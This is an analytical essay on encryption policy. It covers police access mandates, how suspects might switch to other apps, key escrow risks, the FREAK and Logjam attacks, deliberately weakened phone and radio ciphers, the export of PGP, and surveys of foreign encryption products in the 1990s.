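Even if the claim is true, it describes suspects who believe the default app protects them. The police also need most of those suspects to keep using it after it changes.

Suppose that of 1,000 suspects, 900 use the default messaging app and 100 use a tool of their own that keeps their messages hidden from the police. The government then makes the app's provider build in access. The police still cannot read the 100 suspects' messages, so how much they gain depends on how many of the 900 switch to something else that the police cannot read.

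| Share of the 900 who leave | Suspects the police can still read |
|---|---|
| None | 900 |
| 20% | 720 |
| 50% | 450 |
| 90% | 90 |

Suppose 100 of 1,000 suspects already have their own encryption tools. If 20% of the rest switch to such tools, the police can still read the messages of 720 suspects, and the policy looks like a success. If 90% switch, the police can read the messages of only 90. The number of determined users at the start matters much less. At a 20% switching rate, starting with 200 determined users instead of 100 lowers the number of readable suspects by 80, while raising the switching rate from 20% to 90% lowers it by 630.

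Critics and defenders can agree that determined users will always get encryption and still disagree about the policy. Critics expect most suspects to leave an app once they hear that the police can read it, while defenders expect most to stay, out of ignorance or laziness, or because everyone they know uses it.

The share of suspects who leave an app can differ from the share of conversations police can no longer read, because a conversation has at least two sides. Suppose the 900 suspects talk to one another at random and 20% leave. If a pair's conversations move only when both people have left, police lose 4% of the conversations. If one person leaving is enough to bring the other along, they lose 36%. A gang whose leader orders everyone to switch is worse for the police than either case.

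The people who leave may also be the ones the police most want. A terrorist planning an attack has more reason to change apps than a man selling stolen bicycles, so the 720 could include most of the thieves and few of the terrorists. But a careful trafficker may have careless customers whose messages can lead the police to him.

The switching rate will probably also rise over time, because suspects learn to avoid the default app each time prosecutors read out messages from it at a trial. If 20% of suspects switch at first and 90% have switched after three years, the policy gives the police three years of declining access. That may be worth having, just as the officials who ran the export controls thought their own delay was worthwhile. But a government would have to weigh it against drawbacks that continue after most suspects have switched.

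Switching is also easier than it was. Mitch Kapor, a co-founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, told Jarvis and Martin that a person "had to be a technical expert to use PGP". Today a suspect who distrusts his messaging app can install another free one in a few minutes and ask his friends to do the same. The suspects in the FBI's 1999 figures had to learn a difficult program to protect themselves, so their inertia is a poor guide to what suspects would do now.

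## The argument that weakened encryption harms its lawful users

A restriction on encryption applies to everyone who obeys it, and hardly any of them are suspects. In the earlier example, 20% of 900 suspects leave an app whose messages the police can read, and 720 stay. If the app has a million users and all the others stay too, 999,100 people who aren't suspects have weaker protection, or almost 1,400 for each remaining suspect. That ratio rises as more suspects leave.

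Critics of weakened encryption argue that criminals and foreign spies can exploit the same weakness as the police. If the government limits the length of keys, as the American export rules did, anyone with enough computing power can find them. If it allows long keys but requires someone to keep a copy, an attacker can steal the copy, bribe an employee or forge a request.

Short keys have exposed a very large number of people to attack, but the researchers who discovered this did not identify any victims. Most of the documented thefts and illegal wiretaps involve systems built to give the authorities access.

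### Keeping a copy of the key

In May 1997 eleven cryptographers and security specialists, including Whitfield Diffie, Ronald Rivest and Steven Bellovin, published *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 1997). The study examined what any system would need in order to give police the access that the American government wanted, rather than judging particular products. The government wanted police to be able to get keys without the user's knowledge, within two hours, at any time of day, for phone calls and other live communications as well as stored files.

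Businesses have some use for spare keys, because an employee who loses the key to an encrypted file may lose the file. They don't need spare keys for phone calls, because if a call's key fails, the two phones can set up a new one. A company can also keep its spare keys in its own building, with a manager who knows the staff. The government's version needed outside agents who would hand over keys in secret, so the owner of a key could not tell if someone had misused it.

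Those agents would hold many customers' keys in one place, which would make them worth attacking. Each encrypted message would also have to include information about where to find its key, which would show a thief where to look. Splitting every key between two agents would reduce the danger, but it would at least double the agents' costs, and someone would still have to combine the halves quickly.

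Escrow also conflicts with a design called forward secrecy. Two phones can create a fresh key for each call and destroy it when the call ends. After that, nobody can decrypt a recording of the call, not even the callers. An escrow system has to keep the key, or some means of recovering it, in case the police ask later. Someone who breaks into the system years later can then decrypt recordings of old calls.

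The other main objection in "The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption" was complexity. The United States had over 17,000 law enforcement agencies, and more than 800 encryption products were on sale worldwide. For every request, a key recovery agent would have to check the officer's identity, the court order, the target and the dates, then send the right key to the right person within two hours. A criminal who stole one officer's digital signature key could forge requests for many other people's keys. Researchers had found flaws even in the NSA's Clipper system.

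Abelson and his co-authors concluded that building a secure system on this scale was "far beyond the experience and current competency of the field". They did not estimate how often it would fail, or compare the damage from failures with the crimes it might help police solve. Their conclusion also depended on the field's competence in 1997, which could improve.

All eleven authors returned to the question, with four others, in *Keys Under Doormats* (Neumann and colleagues, 2015), which argued that the damage would be greater than it would have been twenty years earlier. Internet companies had begun to adopt forward secrecy as good practice and would have to abandon it. Hundreds of thousands of developers would need to build and test access features, whereas the wiretap rules of the 1990s had covered a limited number of telephone companies. Because the police would use the features secretly,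 outsiders would find it harder to test them.

*Keys Under Doormats* also argued that the demand for fast access would rule out the usual protections for a very valuable key, such as storing it offline or dividing it among several people. It cited the theft of several federal agencies' sensitive data from the US Office of Personnel Management as an example of the harm that can follow when many organisations depend on one. That office held personnel records rather than encryption keys, so the theft is only an analogy.

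### FREAK and Logjam

The short keys of the 1990s outlasted the rules that required them. Netscape designed the protocol now called TLS, which encrypts the connection between a browser and a website, when American servers had to work with browsers that had strong encryption at home and weak encryption abroad. Each connection therefore starts with the browser listing the encryption methods it supports and the server picking one. Early versions of the protocol included several export-grade methods, with public keys of no more than 512 bits.

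RSA keys of 512 bits were already breakable when the controls ended. On 22 August 1999, less than four weeks before the White House announced that it would drop the limits on key length, Stefania Cavallar and colleagues factored a 512-bit RSA number. They noted that keys of this length often protected electronic commerce, "at least outside the USA". The calculation took about as much work as 8,400 computers could do in a year at a million instructions a second each.

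Browser makers later stopped offering the export-grade methods, but programmers left the code for them in widely used software, and many servers still accepted them. In 2015 a team from two European research institutes and Microsoft found that an attacker could exploit the old code. The team sent TLS programs messages in the wrong order, and several programs accepted an export-grade key they had not requested (Beurdouche, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2017, *A Messy State of the Union*).

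The attack, which the team named FREAK, requires control of some point on the network between the user and the website, such as a café's wireless router. It works like this:

1. The browser asks the server for ordinary RSA encryption.
2. The attacker changes the request to export-grade RSA.
3. The server replies with a 512-bit key and signs it to prove where it came from.
4. The browser should reject this key, but because of the bug it uses it.
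5. The attacker, having factored the key, can read and alter everything on the connection, while the user sees what looks like a secure page.

Generating an RSA key takes some computation, so many servers made one export-grade key when they started up and used it until they shut down, often days later. Factoring such a key takes hours, which is longer than any browser would wait. Because the servers reused their keys, an attacker could collect a key, break it beforehand and then use it against every vulnerable visitor.

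Matthew Green of Johns Hopkins University, who co-wrote the 2015 report on access, reported in *Attack of the week* (2015) that Nadia Heninger, a cryptographer at the University of Pennsylvania, had broken several export-grade RSA keys on computers rented from Amazon. Each key took about seven and a half hours and cost $104. Green wrote that 36.7% of the 14 million sites with browser-trusted certificates still accepted export-grade RSA. Beurdouche and his co-authors give a lower estimate of more than 25% of servers offering encrypted web pages. The affected sites included those of the White House, the IRS and the NSA, and the FBI's tip page. Safari, Chrome, Internet Explorer and most mobile browsers had the bug on at least some systems.

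A second attack, Logjam, followed the same year. It targets Diffie–Hellman key exchange, in which the browser and the server agree on a secret using a large prime number. Unlike FREAK, which relied on a programming mistake, Logjam exploits a flaw in TLS itself. The server's signature covers the prime it has chosen but not the encryption method. An attacker can therefore request the export-grade version from the server and pass the server's 512-bit prime to the browser, which accepts it as an ordinary choice.

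*Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2019) found that 8.4% of the encrypted sites among the million most popular, or about 45,000, were vulnerable. Some 82% of these used the same prime, which had come with the Apache server software. This made the attack much easier, because most of the computation needed to break Diffie–Hellman depends only on the prime. The team spent a week and about 89,000 processor-hours preparing for each of the two most common primes. They could then break each connection in about 70 seconds. Some browsers gave up sooner, but the team could keep Firefox waiting by sending it harmless warnings that reset its timer.

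Browser makers and server operators fixed both problems after the researchers reported them. Neither team described an attack by anyone else, so FREAK and Logjam show that users of modern browsers in any country were exposed, not that anyone attacked them. Adrian and his co-authors point out that the designers of the 512-bit limit intended such keys to be breakable only by the NSA. Anyone could break one for $104 sixteen years after the first public factoring.

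Software makers deserve part of the blame because they had fifteen years to delete the old methods. Adrian and his co-authors also found a larger weakness that the export rules had not caused. Millions of servers shared a few 1,024-bit primes, and the team estimated that a government could build hardware to break one a year for roughly $13 million. Breaking the most common prime on the web would let it read connections to about 18% of popular encrypted sites. Breaking a second would expose about 66% of virtual private networks of one widespread type, which companies use to link their offices.

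### Phone and radio ciphers with hidden weaknesses

Buyers of American export-grade software could at least find out how long its keys were, but European standards bodies produced ciphers that were much weaker than their key lengths suggested and kept the designs secret.

GEA-1 encrypted internet traffic on GPRS, the service through which many people first went online by mobile phone. A group at the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) designed it in 1998 with a 64-bit key. Beierle, Derbez and colleagues (2021), in *Cryptanalysis of the GPRS Encryption Algorithms GEA-1 and GEA-2*, obtained the design from an anonymous source and found that it was only about as strong as a 40-bit cipher. At the rate used earlier, a trillion keys a second, trying every 40-bit key takes about one second, compared with about seven months for every 64-bit key.

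GEA-1 uses the key to fill three registers, of 31, 32 and 33 bits, which then generate the stream of bits that hides the message. The first and third registers hold 64 bits between them but have only 2 to the power of 40 possible starting positions, when they should have 2 to the power of 64. An attacker can try all of these and look up the matching contents of the second register in a 44.5-gigabyte table prepared in advance. With four large server processors, the team recovered the secret starting position in 25 minutes on average, and could easily work out the key from it.

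To test whether GEA-1's weakness could be an accident, researchers generated a million random pairs of registers with the same lengths as GEA-1's. In 99.8% of the trials, the pair lost fewer than five bits of strength. The worst pair lost nine bits, compared with 24 for GEA-1.

ETSI's report on the design had required the cipher to be "generally exportable", without stating a limit. A French decree of 1998 let people use and import encryption without permission if an attacker could break it in 2^40 attempts. That matches GEA-1's strength exactly. But the decree also had separate exemptions for ordinary mobile phones, so the match does not prove that the designers had the French limit in mind. ETSI later removed most of the doubt about the motive by telling the news site Motherboard that it had "followed export control regulations that limited the strength of GEA-1", according to XDA Developers'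 *Report insinuates that early mobile data networks were deliberately backdoored*.

In the early 2000s few websites encrypted their traffic, so an eavesdropper near a GEA-1 user could have read almost everything the phone sent. By 2021 none of the 100 mobile operators in one survey used the cipher. ETSI had banned it from new phones in 2013, but every phone that Beierle and his co-authors tested still supported it, including an iPhone XR from 2018. Under some conditions, an attacker with a fake base station could make such a phone switch to GEA-1, recover the key and decrypt an earlier session that the operator had protected with a stronger cipher. As a result, the phone industry added a check for GEA-1 to its certification tests.

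A5/2, a cipher for phone calls, had a similar problem. It also had a 64-bit key, but the best attack listed in *Cryptanalysis of GEA-1 and GEA-2*, slides by team member Gaëtan Leurent, takes only 2^16 steps, or about 65,000. The slides label A5/2 an "export version". The industry withdrew it in 2007.

TEA1 is one of the ciphers for TETRA, a radio system that police forces, emergency services, ports and power companies use. In 2023 Carlo Meijer, Wouter Bokslag and Jos Wetzels, of the Dutch security firm Midnight Blue, published the secret ciphers after extracting them from a radio. TEA1 takes an 80-bit key, but one of its first steps reduces the key to 32 bits. That leaves about 4.3 billion possible keys, which an ordinary computer can search in minutes.

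ETSI had worked with national security agencies on TETRA's security standards. In a July 2023 statement, ETSI (2023) wrote that these standards were subject to export control regulations "which determine the strength of the encryption". Other TETRA ciphers do not shorten the key like this, and European police forces generally had a stronger one, so the customers with the weakest encryption were mainly commercial users and authorities outside Europe. ETSI had issued revised standards in October 2022, but existing radios do not become safer until their owners update or replace them.

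The research on GEA-1 and TEA1, like the work on TLS, shows that users were exposed but not that they were harmed. Actual harm would be hard to find, because someone who records radio signals and decrypts them later leaves no trace on the network. The lack of known victims is therefore weak evidence that nobody was listening. Intelligence agencies wanted limits on exported encryption so that they could read foreign messages, and some of those messages must have belonged to law-abiding people.

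### Break-ins at companies that provide wiretaps

Since 1994 American law has required telephone companies to build their networks so that police with a court order can listen to calls. These wiretap systems put access to many people's conversations in one place, as key escrow would, although they do not weaken any encryption because ordinary calls are not end-to-end encrypted. Neumann and his co-authors wrote that state actors and others had exploited weaknesses related to the law's requirements in "a small but troubling number of cases".

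The clearest example of harm comes from Greece, where in 2004 and 2005 unknown intruders took over the wiretapping functions built into Vodafone Greece's telephone exchanges and listened to about 100 mobile phones, including the prime minister's. In another case, Chinese hackers got into a Google database of the accounts that American authorities had under surveillance. They were presumably trying to learn which Chinese agents the United States had discovered, as Neumann and his co-authors suggest.

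The largest known case became public in October 2024, when the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese hackers, whom Microsoft calls Salt Typhoon, had broken into several American carriers. On 13 November the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) confirmed that the hackers had stolen customers' call records and intercepted the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics. The hackers had also copied some information that was subject to court-ordered requests from law enforcement. The White House later said at least nine American carriers were affected.

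This seriously harmed lawful users, but the wiretap systems' role is less certain. The joint statement confirms that the hackers obtained information connected with surveillance orders, but it does not say they got in through the wiretap systems. Hackers who control a carrier's equipment can often get call records and unencrypted calls without such a system. Salt Typhoon is therefore better evidence of the danger of storing surveillance information than of requiring wiretap systems.

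The hack of the phone carriers changed what officials told the public about encryption. In December 2024 Jeff Greene, a senior CISA official, advised Americans to use encrypted messaging and, where they could, encrypted calls. CISA then published guidance telling likely targets, such as senior officials and politicians, to use only end-to-end encrypted communications, and it named Signal as an example. The FBI recommended "responsibly managed" encryption, by which it means encryption that still lets the provider give readable messages to a court. A hacker who broke into such a provider could get those messages too, as happened with the carriers.

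### The reply that the risk can be limited

Neumann and his co-authors had asked anyone who wanted an access law to publish concrete technical requirements first, so that others could look for weaknesses. In November 2018, two officials of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, partly met this request in *Principles for a More Informed Exceptional Access Debate*, an essay for the website Lawfare. Ian Levy was technical director of GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre, and Crispin Robinson was GCHQ's technical director for cryptanalysis. They accepted that governments should not have unrestricted access and could not expect to gain access every time, but argued that access to particular suspects' messages need not endanger everyone else.

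Levy and Robinson suggested a way for police to read end-to-end encrypted group chats without a store of keys. In such a chat, each phone makes sure that every member can decrypt the messages, and it gets the list of members from the provider's server. With legal authority, the provider could add the police as a silent member and stop the suspect's phone from displaying the usual notice. The chat would remain encrypted, with one extra "end". Levy and Robinson thought this was no more intrusive than an ordinary telephone tap.

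Adding the police to a chat as a silent member avoids some of the objections in the 1997 and 2015 reports. Phones could still delete their keys after use, so the police would receive new messages but could not decrypt recordings of earlier ones. There would also be no archive of keys to steal. Someone who took control of the provider's server could add a silent member to any chat, but would have to do so for each target.

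In May 2019, 47 organisations, companies and security experts, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and WhatsApp, answered GCHQ in an open letter. They objected mainly to hiding the extra member from users. The provider would have to change its app so that it could mislead users about who was in a conversation, and everyone would have to install that version because nobody knows in advance who will become a suspect. A hacker or a dishonest employee could then use the same function. The provider would also have to defeat a check in many apps that lets two people compare codes to make sure nobody has inserted a false key.

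Someone who takes over a provider's server may already be able to add a member to a chat, but the users have a chance of noticing. The proposal would remove that warning. The added risk depends on how often people read the notices or compare the codes, and on how well the provider guards its server. Levy replied that the proposal was hypothetical and meant to start a discussion.

In April 2018, Ray Ozzie, a former chief software architect at Microsoft, proposed a way for police to unlock phones. Each phone would store its passcode in a form that only the manufacturer could decrypt. Police who had the phone and a warrant would send the encrypted passcode to the manufacturer, which would decrypt it and send it back. The phone would then stop working normally, so that nobody could use the method unnoticed. A thief with the manufacturer's key would still need the phone, which rules out mass surveillance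 over the internet.

Ozzie pointed out that manufacturers already protect the secret keys they use to approve software updates. Green answered that manufacturers use those keys fairly rarely, whereas the police would send in thousands of phones. He also doubted that the chip meant to disable an opened phone could resist attack, since hackers had defeated similar chips.

Both designs rely on the company to refuse improper requests. Neumann and his co-authors thought jurisdiction might be the greatest obstacle to any access system, and asked whether a British developer whose app had users in China would have to give the Chinese police access. A company with staff or sales in a country cannot easily refuse to give that country's government the same access it already gives another government.

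## Whether export controls kept strong encryption from foreigners who wanted it

If published encryption cannot be contained, foreigners who wanted strong encryption in the 1990s should have been able to get it despite American export rules. Philip Zimmermann's PGP is the best-known case, partly because the government spent three years deciding whether to prosecute anyone over it.

### How PGP got abroad

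Anyone could legally give encryption software to other Americans, but sending it abroad without a licence was a federal crime. Zimmermann said he meant PGP for people in the United States. In June 1991 a friend put it on the internet. Zimmermann refused to name the friend (Hoffman 1995, *Encryption Policy for the Global Information Infrastructure*). His lawyer, Philip Dubois, wrote in *Dubois' correspondence* that attempts to keep the program inside the country had failed, and that Zimmermann could have stopped others from exporting it only by never releasing it.

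Zimmermann told a House subcommittee in October 1993 that PGP had "spread organically all over the world" (*Testimony of Philip Zimmermann*, 1993). The Software Publishers Association had said in June that people could get the program free, install it easily and use it legally throughout Europe. Both wanted looser export rules, so they had a reason to overstate how far PGP had spread. But the government also assumed, when it began its investigation, that PGP had left the country.

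The cipher in these copies was strong. PGP had replaced Zimmermann's own flawed design with IDEA, a Swiss cipher with a 128-bit key. American rules barred Europeans from receiving PGP even though its main cipher came from Europe.

Even people who tried to keep foreigners from downloading their software found it difficult. Stephen Walker (1993), in *Testimony*, told the same subcommittee how his company, Trusted Information Systems of Maryland, gave away an email encryption program to users in the United States and Canada. The program's file name appeared only in a file that warned users elsewhere to stop, and the company kept changing the name so that nobody could skip the warning. It also refused requests that clearly came from other countries. Walker admitted that a foreigner with an account on an American computer could still get the program. The company asked the State Department and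 the NSA to approve this arrangement and never received an answer.

The government's own standards body, NIST, posted source code for DES without an export warning, and computers in Denmark, the United Kingdom and Taiwan immediately copied it. According to Hoffman, the document was soon available around the world, along with a notice that exporting it from the United States was illegal.

### The investigation

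The US Customs Service opened a formal investigation into PGP's export in 1993, two months before the White House announced the Clipper chip. Jarvis and Martin could not establish who had prompted the investigation. They think someone may have encouraged Customs to act because free encryption without escrowed keys was an obstacle to the Clipper plan, but the timing is their only evidence.

A federal grand jury in San Jose, California, then considered whether Zimmermann had broken the export laws. He faced up to 51 months in prison. Prosecutors would have had to show that he had exported PGP or conspired to do so, but he said he had not put it on the internet himself. Dubois also pointed out that no law settled whether posting a program on a network that foreigners could reach counted as an export. A fundraising appeal for Zimmermann's defence claimed that the government wanted a conviction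 to establish that it did.

On 11 January 1996 the US Attorney's office announced, without giving a reason, that it would not prosecute Zimmermann. William Keane, the prosecutor who had overseen the investigation, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the decision "shouldn't be interpreted as meaning anything" and said, "I caution people against concluding the Internet is now free for export" (quoted in McCullagh 1996). Zimmermann's lawyer also warned supporters that exporting encryption software was still illegal and that anyone who did it would probably face prosecution (*Dubois' email followup to Zimmermann's reaction to the investigations end*).

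The case therefore left the law as unclear as before. Foreigners who already had PGP could keep using it, and a conviction would not have changed that, though it might have frightened other American programmers.

### Source code on paper

While the investigation was still open, MIT Press printed PGP's source code as a book. The State Department had already ruled in 1994 that another book, Bruce Schneier's *Applied Cryptography* (1993), which contains source code for several ciphers, could be exported but a diskette with the same code could not. The engineer Phil Karn challenged that distinction in court. By the time Karn applied to export the diskette, Schneier's book had sold about 15,000 copies, more than 1,500 of them overseas, according to Jarvis and Martin.

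A foreign reader of the PGP book could scan the pages, use character-recognition software to turn them back into text, and compile the program. The hobbyist site phreak.fm (2026) says this would have taken hours. That seems optimistic, since one misread character can stop a program from compiling, and the reader would have to find the error. Typing in a single cipher from Schneier's *Applied Cryptography* would have been much less work. Digital Data Security, a New Zealand company that sold encryption software, found that book on sale in an Auckland bookshop and listed other books in the country's public libraries that contained encryption code.

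The PGP book mattered more legally than practically. Foreigners had been able to download the program for years, but it was available because somebody had apparently broken the export rules. The book offered a way to send the same code abroad without breaking them.

### Counting the products

In May 1993 the Software Publishers Association commissioned a survey to show that foreigners had many encryption programs to choose from besides PGP. It wanted to rebut officials who had said that no foreign products existed and that export controls were therefore not costing American firms sales.

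The researchers searched product literature, reference guides and the trade press, and asked the association's members, cryptographers and internet users for tips. At least two people read whatever literature they could get on each product, and the team telephoned manufacturers about unclear details. They left out products that encrypted only faxes or telephone calls.

The association announced its first results on 4 June, in a statement that Mulivor (1993) reposted as *SPA Press Release*. It had found 143 foreign products and 133 American ones, and concluded that the United States "no longer dominates the encryption field". That conclusion was premature. The researchers had looked into only 80 of the 143 foreign products, and 48 of those 80 used DES. By the time Walker testified four months later, the association had found more American products than foreign ones in the same survey, 288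 to 264.

Trusted Information Systems continued the survey after 1993, counting 1,181 products worldwide by 30 March 1996 and 1,619 by December 1997. In 1999 two of the people who had worked on it, Lance Hoffman of George Washington University and David Balenson of the company's former research division, led an update of its list of foreign products. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) listed 805 products from 35 countries outside the United States. The team had appealed for information on internet newsgroups and mailing lists, but found most of the new products with web search engines. Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry lobby that opposed the controls, provided part of the funding.

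Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar (2016) later tried to repeat the exercise in *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* and found 865 products from 55 countries, 546 of them from outside the United States.

| Date | Survey | Foreign products | American products | Foreign share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 1993 | Software Publishers Association | 143 | 133 | 52% |
| October 1993 | Software Publishers Association | 264 | 288 | 48% |
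| October 1994 | Software Publishers Association | 394 | 476 | 45% |
| March 1996 | Trusted Information Systems | 1,181 with American ones | – | – |
| December 1997 | Trusted Information Systems | 656 | 963 | 41% |
| May 1999 | George Washington University | 805 | not updated | – |
| February 2016 | Schneier and colleagues | 546 | 319 | 63% |

The figures from 1993 to 1999 come from one growing database, so they do not confirm one another as separate surveys would. The people who kept it also had a stake in the result, because Walker's company sold encryption products and had lost foreign business to the controls. The company said it had brochures for all the products listed, which is some evidence that they existed, but nobody who supported the controls chose what to include.

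The database also seems to have kept products after they disappeared from the market. The 1999 team added 149 new foreign products to the 656 listed in December 1997, for a total of exactly 805. This means none of the 656 was removed in 17 months, though it is unlikely that all of them were still available. Very few of the products from 1999 appeared in the 2016 survey.

The 1999 report also lists 512 foreign companies in at least 67 countries, nearly twice as many countries as made the products, because it includes distributors, which sold encryption without making any. One British manufacturer in the 1993 survey had distributors in 13 countries, including Bahrain, Malta and Singapore. To cut off the supply at its source, the United States would have had to persuade the governments of all the countries that made the products, while customers could find a local seller in any country on the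 longer list. Some local sellers held no stock. The distributor in Bahrain told Walker that everything he sold came straight from the factory in England.

### What the counts prove

At a meeting in July 1993, a government representative objected that the existence of foreign products proved little and that the industry should show their effect on the market. Walker replied that the Commerce Department required only proof of existence when it assessed the foreign availability of other goods. He suspected that officials would keep asking for more evidence to put off a decision.

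The government's objection was a reasonable answer to complaints about lost sales. An advisory committee to the Commerce Department, whose 1998 findings Hoffman and colleagues reprinted, also thought the number of foreign programs was a poor measure of the controls' effect. But market share matters much less to a foreigner who wants to protect his own messages. He needs one good program he can get. The other 804 do him little good, except that they would make it harder for any one government to cut him off.

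The number of strong products matters more. Of the 264 foreign products in October 1993, 123 used DES. American firms could rarely export DES, but Michael Wiener had already designed a machine to break it that a rich government could afford to build. By 1998 someone had built a DES-breaking machine for about $250,000.

In 1999, at least 167 of the 805 foreign products surveyed, about a fifth, used strong encryption. Most of these used Triple DES, which applies DES three times with two or three keys, and 54 used IDEA. The true number was probably higher, because the count included only products that used one of five ciphers. Mitsubishi of Japan, for instance, was selling products that used its own 128-bit cipher, MISTY, which was not one of the five.

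At least some customers could also buy the products in practice. Walker's company ordered file-encryption programs from firms in Israel, Britain, Denmark, Germany and Russia, and all of them arrived within days. The German manufacturer uti-maco had a distributor in Connecticut who delivered the next day and needed no permission from Germany.

Walker took this as proof that other countries hardly restricted their exports, but his company, the customer, was in Maryland. The Commerce Department and the NSA studied the same question for the White House in 1995. Banisar (1996), in *EPIC*, published the summary of their report after it was released with the secret passages blacked out. According to the summary, every major producer of commercial encryption controlled exports to some extent, and some apparently restricted sales to the United States less than the United States restricted sales to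 them. This might be because relations were friendly, or because DES was an American standard. A customer in Libya might have waited much longer than Walker did, or received nothing.

That customer could still have gone to a trade fair. Digital Data Security describes the 1998 CeBIT fair in Germany, where about 60,000 visitors came to see security technology. Companies from Russia, Latvia, Argentina, Hong Kong and many other places were selling strong encryption there, and some gave demonstration copies to anyone who stopped by. The New Zealand company was complaining that its own government would not let it do the same, so it had reason to overstate its competitors' freedom, but it did collect more than a thousand pages of their brochures.

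Schneier and colleagues go further than any of this evidence allows when they write that the 1999 survey showed that export restrictions "did nothing to reduce" the availability of encryption products around the world. A count of foreign products cannot show that, because nobody knows how many strong products foreigners could have bought if American firms had been free to sell theirs. The controls removed most strong American products from legal sale abroad. They may also have increased the number of foreign ones, since people American embassies consulted in Switzerland, Denmark and Britain said the controls had encouraged local firms to develop their own encryption.

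The 2016 survey by Schneier and colleagues cannot establish whether the controls kept strong encryption from foreigners either, since the United States had dropped most of them sixteen years earlier. But it shows how varied the supply had become by then. Germany alone had 112 products, countries as small as Belize and St Kitts and Nevis had at least one each, and 44% of the foreign products were free.

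### Whether the foreign products were any good

Walker called the DES programs he had bought "first rate". The National Research Council, which examined his company's collection of brochures and manuals, was much less impressed. The manual for one foreign product suggested that a user called Bill might choose "billbum" as a key. Another, a British program, accepted a one-letter key, though it advised using at least six characters. It treated capital and small letters as the same, so a six-character key of letters and digits had about 2.2 billion possible values, about one five-hundredth as many as the 40-bit keys in export-grade American software.

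Several of these faults would have hurt careless users more than determined ones. The British program also accepted keys of up to 78 characters, which could give the full strength of DES. A program from New Zealand used ordinary DES if the key had eight characters or fewer, and Triple DES if it was longer. Someone who understood the manual could get decent protection from either program. But users could do nothing about a fault the maker had built in, such as the Israeli product's "super-password".

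Trusted Information Systems had brochures for more than 800 products but, for lack of money and staff, had obtained fewer than 10% of the products themselves. The brochures revealed bad design, but brochures do not show whether the programmers made mistakes or whether a product encrypts anything at all.

The NSA obtained and tested 28 encryption programs from 22 foreign firms in 10 countries. The makers said that 21 of the programs used DES, and the other seven used their makers' own ciphers. The Commerce Department said in a press release that some were less secure than advertised. The results are blank in Banisar's copy of the summary, so outsiders could not tell how many programs "some" meant. The NSA wanted to keep the controls, and its finding supported the view that foreign competition was weaker than it looked.

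Hoffman and colleagues emphasized the opposite in 1999. They reported that quality varied greatly everywhere, but that foreign and American products were comparable on average and some foreign ones were very good. They based this on products that Balenson's laboratory had bought or downloaded over six years, but did not say how many the laboratory had tested, or how. The laboratory's parent company had already described foreign quality as comparable in 1996, when it had obtained few of the products on its list.

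These findings conflict less than they seem to. Foreign products could be as good as American ones on average and still include many bad ones, because, as the council acknowledged, many American products were bad too. The average also mattered little to a determined user, who wanted the best product he could find. His main problem was telling which one that was. The Commerce Department and the NSA observed that customers had no way to determine how strong a product was and usually relied on the label, the price and the maker's reputation. A foreign company could therefore buy a DES program and wrongly believe its files were safe.

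PGP had an advantage over most commercial products because its source code was public. Other cryptographers could look for mistakes in it, as they had done with Zimmermann's first cipher, and users who could not read code could at least find out what those cryptographers thought.

### What foreigners could not buy ready-made

The controls were most effective on encryption built into ordinary software, where the 1995 government study found no foreign products. About 75% of the word processors, spreadsheets, databases and similar programs on foreign markets, with or without encryption, were American. William Reinsch, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told a Senate committee in *New Directions in Commercial Encryption Policy* (1996) that the vast majority of general-purpose products with encryption used keys of 40 bits or less, so that their makers could export them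 freely. Foreign security programs competed with American ones, but customers usually had to order them directly from the manufacturer.

A foreigner in 1995 could encrypt a document with a separate program, but probably could not buy a word processor that did it well. The extra step was an inconvenience for someone who cared enough to take it. The product surveys contain no data on how many people did.

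Foreign firms soon found ways to strengthen American software after its sale. Brokat, a German company founded in 1994, sold banks a system that gave their customers 128-bit encryption even if those customers used an export version of an American browser with 40-bit keys. By 1998 Brokat had half the European market for internet banking software. Baltimore Technologies, based in Ireland and Britain, sold a similar product that passed all of a browser's traffic through its own 128-bit program. Several such firms advertised the American controls as a reason to buy from them. Cybernetica of Estonia promised "full strength cryptographic security with long keys and no backdoors".

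American companies also found lawful ways to supply foreigners. The National Research Council described how a company could write a program without encryption and sell the source code to a friendly foreign firm, which would add the encryption and sell the result from its own country. Walker's company could not export its email program even to the British Ministry of Defence, so its London office hired British scientists to write a new version from the same published specifications. In 1996 RSA Data Security announced that it would help fund an effort by Chinese government scientists to develop encryption software, which the council thought might be stronger than anything RSA could easily export.

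### Which foreigners the controls could still reach

Major powers did not need these products because they had strong encryption of their own. The National Research Council thought large corporations and other rich governments were the most likely to develop their own systems too, because they had the money to do it and the most to lose.

Small companies and poorer governments were more likely to depend on what they could buy, and they were the customers least able to tell a good foreign product from a bad one. If the controls denied strong encryption to anyone who actively wanted it, they were probably the ones who went without. But the council thought that hundreds of thousands of people had the skill to download an encryption program from the internet. It also noted that the hostile states of most interest to American intelligence were the least likely to hesitate to pirate American software.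 Shops in the United States sold strong programs with labels warning buyers not to take them abroad, and Walker remarked that these labels may have helped some foreigners identify the programs they wanted.

By 1993 at the latest, a ministry in a poor country could protect its email and files with PGP if one official had an internet connection or knew someone with a copy on diskette. It is less clear whether the ministry could have encrypted its phone calls, because the 1993 survey excluded voice products. Walker demonstrated encrypted calls between two computer workstations, using versions of the software from Finland, Sweden and Australia, but few ministries would have had such machines.

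## Whether the law could stop people publishing encryption code

When prosecutors dropped the PGP investigation in January 1996, they left open whether an American could legally put encryption software on the internet. Two people had already sued over similar questions, and a third did so later that year. All three had asked officials whether they needed a licence, unlike most of the people who spread PGP.

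The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to restrict speech. Courts are especially hostile to prior restraints, which are rules that require permission before publishing. But the government may require a licence to export a machine, and source code resembles both a publication and a machine. A programmer can read it to learn how a cipher works, and once it is compiled, a computer can run it to encrypt messages.

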